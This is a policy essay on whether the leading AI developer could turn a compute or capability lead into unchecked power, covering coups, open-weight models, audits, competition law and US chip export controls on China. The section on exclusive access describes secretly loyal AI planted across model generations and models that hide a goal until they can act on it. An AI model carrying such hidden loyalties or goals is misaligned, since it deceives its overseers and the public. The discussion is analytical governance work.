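For now, the gaps between AI developers seem to be a matter of months. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. At the current pace of progress, the longest tasks that open-weight models can handle would be roughly a third to a half as long as the leader's. Lifland (2026) would like many years of slower development to make AI safe, but says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". In May, Epoch AI judged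 in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI at coding but definitely still in the race, and that Meta was spending heavily to catch up.

All these comparisons rely mainly on released models, which may be misleading. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies have stronger models in-house, and that the acceleration shows up only when these are counted. Any lab could therefore be more advanced than its public models suggest, so nobody outside the companies can be very sure how the labs rank, let alone how far apart they are.

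A lead in compute would be harder to copy than a lead in methods. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five.

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and it depends on several assumptions. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and the world total roughly tripled that year, but these records are short for a five-year projection. OpenAI's target for 2027 might mean that the electrical capacity of its data centres grows more slowly, about 2.5 times a year rather than three. The calculation also assumes that the two companies' spending doesn't raise the world total much. The projection can't continue past the fifth year, because their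 share would soon exceed 100%. From then on they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling annual investment in AI data centres and chips, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

Even taken at face value, the example ends with two companies sharing 80%, and neither has to be far ahead of the other. The evidence for premise 1 is stronger if "the first" can mean a small group that pulls away from everyone else. A single lab might still pull away if its research sped up sharply while it kept its best models to itself, but the gaps so far show little sign of this.

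### How a lead could turn into power

Premise 2 holds that the lead would become power that nobody else can check. In the strongest version of this claim, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that this will be possible, because it would require many demanding technical conditions. But a smaller lead could still do plenty of harm. Somebody who used it to take over one country would have power that nobody in that country could check, even if other countries could.

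The most direct route to power is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a few executives or officials with sole use of AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They could develop autonomous weapons without employing anyone who might object or talk to the press, or hack military robots the state had already deployed. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

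Exclusive access would also make it easier to build secretly loyal AI, which would appear to follow the law while serving one person. A chief executive could have AI researchers plant this loyalty in the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until a secretly loyal system was running military equipment. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide a goal until they get the chance to act on it. Forethought acknowledges that all of this would need AI far more capable than what existed in 2025, when its report came out. It thinks a single leading project would make a coup significantly more likely, but that the risk would remain serious even if several companies were equally advanced, because it also depends on who within a company or government has access.

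Anthropic's Mythos is a real but mild case of exclusive access. In 2026 the company released the model only to selected organisations, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This let those organisations repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. The precaution was sensible, and there is no sign that Anthropic used the model to gain power over anyone. But it meant that a private company chose who got protection first, while keeping a tool that most governments lacked. Forethought had warned that people might demand exclusive access on grounds of security. Those grounds were good in this case, but because they can be good, it would be hard to recognise a case where they were only a pretext.

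AI companies keep an advantage over outsiders even after they release a model. Wildeford estimates that they run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, so they can get much more out of the same model.

Economic growth offers a slower route. If two countries start with economies of equal size and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first economy will be about ten times as large as the second after a decade. The first country could then outspend the other on almost anything, including weapons. Growth of 30% would be extraordinary, but many researchers take the possibility seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster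 within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

This route conflicts with the previous one, because a company earns money from AI by selling it, and every sale gives someone else some of the capability. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 because so many other businesses were using its models. A front-runner that wanted both wealth and exclusive capabilities would have to sell weaker models and keep the best for itself, or compete with its customers. Rivals could see either happening, but they might not be able to do much about it.

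A military advantage could arrive faster than an economic one. Patell and Guest give new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and highly effective influence operations as examples. Rendall and colleagues mention worries that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Any of these would threaten nuclear deterrence, which is also the main reason to doubt that an AI lead could be decisive.

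### Deterrence, slow adoption and the state

A country with nuclear weapons can deter an enemy with better AI as long as it can do unbearable damage in return. If a state could launch 1,000 warheads and AI-designed defences stopped 99% of them, ten would still get through. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such defences even if a superintelligence had designed them. Against a large nuclear power, a front-runner would therefore need near-perfect defences and enough confidence in them to risk losing several cities.

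Nuclear weapons are a strong reason to doubt that the first builder would gain a decisive advantage over Russia or China, but not much reason to doubt that it would gain most other kinds of power. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. An arsenal can't stop a rival's economy from growing, and it wouldn't help citizens whose own leaders have seized power, because those leaders would control it.

Fear of an AI lead could be dangerous even when the lead isn't decisive. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might attack while it still had one. The leader could promise restraint, but Patell and Guest explain that rivals might not believe the promise because it would have to hold after the leader had become far more powerful. By then, the leader would have little to lose by breaking it compared with what it could gain, and the people who made it might have left office or changed their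 minds.

Others expect slow adoption to prevent a sudden shift. New ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they affect an economy or an army, and generals won't trust a new system with weapons, which gives rivals time to catch up. This seems right for economic growth, and for coups that need AI soldiers and civil servants. It is less reassuring about a small group with exclusive access, who could hack existing systems or plan an ordinary coup without waiting for wider adoption. AI companies also adopt their own tools faster than other organisations do, so research may speed up long before hospitals and ministries change. Military competition could shorten the delay as well, if one side thinks the other has stopped being careful.

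However capable its models, a lab also has offices and data centres in a country with police, courts and an army, so the government could seize the models, buy access to them or forbid the company to run them. The US government has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Patell and Guest think it may become more closely entwined with these companies. An American company therefore seems unlikely to become more powerful than the US government.

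But the state can only use its authority if it knows what is happening. In November the public learned about the acceleration at Anthropic because the company had invited METR in, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full assessment and endorses a suggestion to subpoena the company. If officials took control, they would gain the exclusive access that the executives had lost, the trade-off 80,000 Hours sees in government oversight.

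### The American nuclear monopoly

From its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also made roughly half the world's manufactured goods. If a technological lead readily turns into lasting power over rivals, it should have done so then.

The United States built the first atomic bombs, but it did not pull away from the Soviet Union or gain lasting power over it. In 1946 the Americans proposed handing atomic energy to an international authority and giving up their own bombs once the authority's controls were in place, but the Soviet government refused and carried on building its own. In February 1948 communists took control of Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

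Part of the reason is that the United States had few bombs during its monopoly. It had only about a dozen in 1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, which might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to strike first, which would have meant killing hundreds of thousands of people to prevent something that might never happen. An AI lead might be easier to use, because hacking, persuasion and economic pressure can be secret or gradual and can stop well short of mass killing. American restraint with the bomb is therefore only limited evidence that whoever leads in AI would show restraint.

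The monopoly also ended sooner than expected. American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed on the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. The Americans and British had also tried to control the essential input, buying up uranium around the world from 1944 onwards. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed they had little good ore. They found enough in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. A second source of advanced chips is much harder to find than a second source of uranium was, but the espionage succeeded as a sceptic about AI leads would predict.

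The comparison with the atomic bomb understates the danger from AI in one respect. Having a bomb doesn't help a country make the next one, and the American lead of about four years shrank as the Soviets worked. A lead in AI might instead grow if the leader's models were doing the research, so even a lead of a few months could eventually matter more than the American one did.

The nuclear monopoly also belonged to a government from the beginning. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium, but had no say over the bombs because the government owned the reactors, the plutonium and the weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, own their models and mostly rent the chips that run them from other private companies.

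## Whether competition, open models and law would keep power spread

The third premise, that only compute gatekeeping would stop power from concentrating in time, is easy to doubt because a leading company already faces rivals, open-weight models, laws and a public that can defend itself. But rivals and open-weight models restrain the leader only while they stay close behind it. A court or government can still act once the leader is far ahead, provided it finds out in time and remains stronger than the company.

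### The case for power staying spread by default

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, argued in a post that events had already refuted the fear of a single runaway model. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it. Sacks reasoned that a lab whose model could rapidly improve itself would leave the others behind, but the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks and companies kept overtaking one another. He also wrote that five American companies were competing at the frontier, that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and that people still had to set the models' goals and check their work.

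The leading models were still close in capability more than a year later. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's newest model tied with another Anthropic model, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Competition stops one lab from owning the best model. In their Forethought essay on whether there should be just one Western AGI project, Davidson and Hadshar point out that it also pushes labs to sell better AI sooner, to more people and for less money. Rival labs also have the expertise to spot misconduct and a good reason to expose it.

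Power might stay spread even if one lab got ahead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. The missing quadrant is their own position, which takes seriously both AI's potential and the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They think too few other people do this. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing institutions often take only the bottlenecks seriously.

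Kapoor and colleagues note that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They treat this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs. Similar bottlenecks would slow a front-runner and give rivals and governments time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests.

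To gain lasting power, then, a front-runner would have to outpace its competitors, stay well ahead of open models and turn its lead into influence before anyone else adapted. Doing all three would be hard, so these obstacles are considerably more reassuring together than any one of them is alone.

All three obstacles could fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is about 3% if the failures are independent, but close to 30% if a sudden acceleration in AI research would cause them all. A lab whose AI did most of its research could leave its competitors and the open models behind in the same few months, and slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop it from hacking existing systems.

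Sacks's evidence can't rule out a sudden acceleration that lets one lab pull away. Labs would be close together now whether or not that was coming, so their closeness mainly shows that none has pulled away yet. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic" and could change.

### What open-weight models spread

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's calculation from public releases in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

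These open models limit what a leader can charge. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. Using K3 through Moonshot's own service costs about a third as much as using a comparable closed model. A leader that raised its prices sharply would therefore lose many customers.

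Open models are further behind in hacking, which matters more for seizing power. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open models score as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. A front-runner could do serious damage in six months if it had a capability worth using and nobody else had prepared.

Running the best open models also takes a lot of hardware. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the technology columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) calculated what it would cost a company to run its own copy of the free K3 model. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "expert" subnetworks at a time, but all 2.8 trillion parameters must be in fast memory for it to answer quickly. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts.

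A medium-sized company could afford one such installation, while Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 chips could hold about 300. People with less hardware have to use weaker models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score on an index where K3 scored 57, and that the best for a single chip scores 23 points below it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, high computing costs were the most common obstacle to using open models.

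Even Moonshot had too little compute, so it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions eight days before it released K3's weights. But *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot tested K3 on other suppliers' chips as well as Nvidia's, so a user whom Nvidia refused might be able to run K3 on another supplier's chips.

Open models also depend on a developer near the frontier choosing to publish. Nvidia has signed an open letter defending open models and has a commercial reason to, because people who download a free model need chips to run it. But a lab whose newest model was speeding up the lab's research would have a strong reason to keep the weights secret. The lab could also make the model harder to copy, as Anthropic has done with Fable 5, which has safeguards against distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one).

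### Why the number of projects could fall

Sacks worried that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. Davidson and Hadshar agree that rising costs will reduce the number of AGI projects, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. By the same reasoning, the number of projects a market can support is about its revenue divided by the cost per project. Revenue of $600 billion a year could support six projects costing $100 billion each, but only two if the cost per project tripled.

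If revenue grew as fast as costs, the number of projects wouldn't have to fall. But the calculation assumes that competitors divide a fixed amount of revenue. If they cut prices to win customers from one another, there would be less revenue to divide and room for fewer projects.

Governments could reduce the number of labs much faster by merging them. In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the US government might become a part-owner, and in October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for full public ownership. Davidson and Hadshar expect heavy government involvement but don't think it has to lead to a merger, because a government can also work with several companies through defence contracts and partnerships.

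### One Western project or several

Merging a country's AI labs into one project would concentrate power in several ways. The project would have more resources than any single lab, no domestic competitor to expose its mistakes, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems. Its leaders could more easily build secret loyalties into its models, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them. The project would also grow closer to the government, because the president's limited attention would no longer be split among several labs.

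Davidson and Hadshar consider ways to make a merged project safer. Private companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But competing labs have to sell good products to survive, while a single project would share its models only because a policy required it to. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it was powerful enough.

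The main arguments for merging American labs into one project are better security and less racing. Thieves would have fewer sites to attack, the government could help protect those sites, and the labs would no longer cut corners to beat one another. But a single project holding everything would be a more tempting target, and the government could require separate labs to meet the same security standards as a merged one.

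The effect on the balance of power between countries is harder to predict. Pooling the labs' chips might increase the American lead over China, giving the United States more power abroad and more time to be careful. But a large official project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the models or blockading Taiwan. A merger justified by the need to beat China would also make it politically harder to slow AI development later.

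Davidson and Hadshar describe a case where merging American labs would spread power. If separate labs were going to leave China far behind, a slower merged project might let China keep up. Power would then be more concentrated within the United States but less concentrated globally. They give this possibility little weight because it depends on several conditions all being true.

A government would have more reason to merge the labs as AI became more dangerous. Competition is therefore most likely to disappear when people need it most, and a compute gate run by the same government wouldn't preserve it.

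### Competition law and duties to share

Competition authorities can block one lab from buying another, which helps before one lab gains a lead, but they can do much less afterwards. American law doesn't forbid a monopoly that a company earned by making a better product, and with narrow exceptions it lets even a monopolist choose its customers. Antitrust cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court didn't order remedies until September 2025. At the current pace, the length of the tasks AI can handle would double about 16 times during a case that long.

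Rules set in advance would be faster. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leading project to offer cheap access to models close to its best. They also suggest requiring it to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms.

This second rule limits the lead by capability rather than by time, so it doesn't become weaker when research speeds up. Buyers would be about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold every year, but only about a month behind if it grew tenfold every month. Davidson and Hadshar think that measures like these, together with outside oversight, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

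To enforce the rule, a regulator would need to know about the leader's best model, even if it was unreleased. Buyers would need enough chips to use what they bought. Access alone might not spread the wealth because, as Stead and Hobbs observe, a developer could make its AI widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

### Audits, monitors and emergency orders

Transparency and audit laws can warn people who might stop a front-runner, though the laws don't stop it themselves. They work best if they cover everything a company is building. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recommends regulating frontier companies instead of particular models, partly because models now change almost weekly. Regulating companies would also cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

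Ball's scheme is voluntary. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This gives a company that sells its best models a decent reason to join, but a front-runner that kept its best models to itself would have much less customer misuse to be sued over, and so much less reason to join.

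California's proposals from November go further, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the monitors could see unreleased models, they might notice a dangerous lead while it was forming, and a shutdown order could then halt the work. An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would recognise recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. Neither the California proposals nor the federal bill is law yet.

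Governments can already act quickly when they want to. On 12 June, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the White House then placed both models under export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew them entirely because the rule was so hard to follow. The government's action thus took a leading lab's best products off the market without restricting anyone's access to chips. However, restricting who may use a model doesn't prevent its developer from training the next one.

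Who receives the warnings also matters. Staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration also has an unpublished framework that amounts to a licensing system for AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) explains that because the framework is unpublished, even the list of covered models is unclear.

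The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* quotes a senior defence official promising to use export controls against companies that don't work with the government. Sacks had called a marriage of corporate and state power the most likely bad outcome from AI. Courts, legislators and the public, as well as the president's staff, would therefore need to see audit results.

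### Public compute and society's own defences

Publicly funded computing gives universities and small companies an alternative to the hyperscalers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* cites the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which pool public computing capacity for wide use. The BigScience research collaboration used publicly granted supercomputing to build an open language model, and a Swiss public consortium has since done something similar.

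Public budgets are far too small to support a serious rival to the leading labs. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal thinks middle powers may never catch up if AI keeps needing enormous amounts of compute and also starts improving itself. Public compute could still support independent research and testing, and give weaker countries a fallback if a foreign company cut them off.

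A compute pool also needs rules about who may use it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* draws these from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and rules that the users could help change. A pool run this way would still be a compute gatekeeper, but its users could hold it to account.

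Society can also make a lead in AI less useful. Kapoor and his co-authors call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. After Mythos, for instance, companies and governments could have focused on repairing software faster, since finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Well-protected networks would be harder for anyone to attack, including a front-runner.

But if organisations adopt AI slowly, they will probably improve their defences slowly too. According to the Stimson Center article, the Trump administration proposed cutting the US cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027. Better software also can't stop officials or executives who already control a system legally. To stop them, a country needs judges, soldiers and civil servants who can refuse an unlawful order, and it needs to test the AI systems that might replace these people for secret loyalties.

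### Which brakes could replace a compute gate

Monitors inside the leading labs, backed by a court or agency that could order a halt, come closest to replacing a compute gate. They would restrain the front-runner directly without restricting anyone else's chips. But they would not help against a lab in another country or a government that was itself the front-runner.

Competition could make a compute gate unnecessary if research sped up gradually and no government merged the labs. Society's defences don't depend on a gate either, but they limit the damage from a lead without preventing anyone from gaining one.

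Open-weight models, duties to share and public compute depend much more on who controls the chips. A regulator checking on unreleased models would also want records of large training runs. These measures may therefore need a gatekeeper that can make chip owners serve others or disclose what they are doing, though it wouldn't need the power to forbid training.

Premise 3 is too strong, because several things other than compute gatekeeping could keep power spread out. It is much more plausible if limited to cases where AI research suddenly accelerates or a government takes over the leading labs.

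## Whether compute controls restrain the leader or its rivals

Premise 4 is that compute gatekeepers would restrain the front-runner. But most compute controls that governments have adopted restrain its rivals instead, which increases concentration.

Suppose three developers have 60, 30 and 10 units of compute, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,600. Halving the second-place developer's compute raises the index to about 5,400, while halving the leader's lowers it to about 3,900. Cutting the leader to 10 units, however, would give an index of 4,400, nearly as high as at the start, and put the old runner-up in the lead. A control on the leader therefore has to apply to whichever developer is leading at the time, or it just replaces one leader with another.

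The same control can also shift from restraining the leader's rivals to restraining the leader, without being rewritten. American rules against selling AI chips to China hold back rivals because American labs are ahead. If a Chinese lab took the lead, those rules would restrain the leader. Either way, they do little about concentration within the United States, where every lab can still buy as many chips as it can find and afford.

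### What the United States changed in November

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres. An interim final rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule but credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it (BIS, 2026).

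According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 is about 26 times that size. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

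The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company, so in these five countries the rule favours the leading country's firms as well as holding China back. Foundries and packaging firms also have fewer ways to show that a chip made for an unapproved designer isn't a restricted AI chip.

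Finally, the rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration never enforced. Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that one aim of the scheme was to concentrate the compute for training large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries.

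How much the new rule restrains China depends on enforcement. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the earlier controls. That is as much power as up to 60 clusters the size of Amazon's would use. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this mismatch could be innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average price of around $400,000, which suggests AI hardware.

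They also point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How much wider the compute gap could get

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how two possible American policies would change the compute gap between the United States and China. Under strict enforcement, the government would stop chip smuggling and unlicensed remote access, and withdraw Nvidia's licences to sell H200 chips to China. Under a transactional policy, it would let Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through American hyperscalers. The estimates for 2030 also depend on how fast China expands its own chip production.

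If the United States has r times as much compute as China, its share of the two countries' total is r/(r + 1).

| Policy | US compute as a multiple of China's | US share | Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before strict enforcement, 2027 | 6 | 86% | 14% |
| Strict enforcement, 2027 | 12 | 92% | 8% |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 17 | 94% | 6% |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 5 | 83% | 17% |
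| Transactional policy, 2027 | 7 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Transactional policy, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5 | 83% | 17% |
| Transactional policy, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3 | 75% | 25% |

The shares are less precise than they look. Rhodium Group compare all the compute installed in the United States, including what foreign firms use, with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they use abroad. A chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents could count on both sides, and one that Microsoft owns in Malaysia might count on neither. The shares also leave out the rest of the world, so America's share of all compute is lower than the table suggests. Rhodium Group think the most likely outcome is a muddle somewhere between the two policies.

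When the American share rises from 86% to 92%, China's share nearly halves, from 14% to 8%. If five American companies each held a fifth of the American total, then at a ratio of 6 each would have 1.2 times as much compute as all Chinese firms combined. At a ratio of 12, each would have 2.4 times as much, which would leave China far behind any one of them.

Strict enforcement would widen the American lead mostly by slowing China, and only slightly by speeding up the United States. Chips are scarce, so American companies would probably buy many of those that China couldn't. But if China has one unit of compute for every six in the United States, halving China's compute would free only half a unit, which would increase American compute by at most about 8%.

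A gap in compute doesn't produce an equivalent gap between models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind American ones, while Parekh puts the previous gap at three to six months. At the current pace of progress, a nine-month lead would let American models handle tasks about 5.7 times as long as Chinese models can, up from roughly two to three times. The export rule would be only part of the cause, because American labs are also stopping Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs.

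### The case for holding China back

The most common defence of export controls is that some country will lead in AI and it should not be an autocracy. In an essay setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. David Feith, in a statement published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, credits the controls with much of China's weakness in chips. He says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

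The argument has some force even for someone who cares only about how concentrated power is. Shares of compute don't show whether anyone can stop the company or country that holds them. An American company with 40% of the world's compute would still face courts, elections and several domestic rivals. A Chinese company with 30% would answer to a government that no voter or judge could overrule. Power might be less concentrated with a large American lead than with a small Chinese one. But this depends on American courts and elections continuing to constrain whoever controls the AI, and export controls do nothing to ensure that.

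Another defence of compute controls is that a wide lead gives the leader room to slow down. In Rhodium Group's summary, Anthropic and its allies reason that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if it slows China down too.

A simple example shows why the American labs' lead alone wouldn't give them enough extra time to work on safety. Suppose they are nine months ahead and slow to half their current pace while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Chinese labs catch up after 18 months, in which the American labs make nine months' worth of progress at their current pace, so slowing down gives them nine extra months for safety work. If export controls also hold Chinese labs to two thirds of their current pace, catching up takes four and a half years and the American labs gain 27 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,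 thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. On these numbers, American labs would get that much time only with the controls.

But the controls don't require American labs to use the time they gain for safety. A lab could just as well use its protected lead to speed up development.

### What the controls could make worse

Strict export controls help to build the lead that anyone who accepts premise 1 should fear. A front-runner whose research is speeding up is easier to catch if its competitors have plenty of chips, and the controls remove some competitors without restricting the front-runner.

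Compute controls could also weaken open-weight models, which help keep power spread out. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and the best American one is about twice as far behind the frontier. If Chinese labs ran out of compute, or stopped publishing their models because they needed the revenue, the gap between the leader and the best model anyone can download might roughly double.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticises the belief that whoever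 first reaches something like AGI wins. It traces the export controls partly to the idea of governing AI through compute.

Bauschard's doubts apply to both the United States and China. If a lead in AI is decisive, an American lead needs checks as much as a Chinese one does. If it isn't, the controls are preventing something less terrible than their supporters claim. Someone could consistently believe that the lead is decisive and that American institutions would handle it better, but they should then care a great deal about what those institutions can do to restrain a leader.

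A separate objection is that controls will make China build its own chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling to China, argues that they speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* attributes a similar worry to critics without that interest, who also think broad restrictions could weaken American firms without clearly improving security. There are already signs of this shift. According to Parekh, Huawei has become central to Chinese AI as smuggled chips, rented chips and American model outputs become harder to get.

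Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of this objection. In the case most favourable to Huang, strict controls cause strong Chinese chip production and a transactional policy keeps it weak. The United States would then have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy. This case is rather generous to Huang, because Beijing is pursuing self-reliance anyway. In every other combination, strict controls leave China further behind than a transactional policy would. So if the two scenarios rest on comparable assumptions about Chinese factories, controls are unlikely to backfire by 2030, though they might achieve nothing lasting.

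The longer-term harm could be greater. If China made its own chips instead of renting compute from American companies, those companies could no longer act as gatekeepers. The United States would then lose its main way to stop a dangerous Chinese training run or to negotiate limits that apply to both countries.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose using compute controls as leverage in negotiations. They expect China to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI industry unless China accepts limits that bind both countries. Controls on the follower could in this way lead to limits on the leader. But the threat works only if the United States would lift the controls once it had a deal. An American government that valued its lead for its own sake would be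 tempted to keep them, and China would presumably know that.

### Controls that would bind the leader

A cap on each developer's share of compute is the most direct way to stop a front-runner from turning its lead into a monopoly on chips. If no developer may use more than 20% of the world's AI compute, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for compute can't exceed 2,000. In general, the ceiling is 100 times the cap in percent. In Epoch AI's example, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share rises from 20% to roughly 80% within five years. If the two started with equal shares, this cap would stop them at a combined 40%, about halfway through that period.

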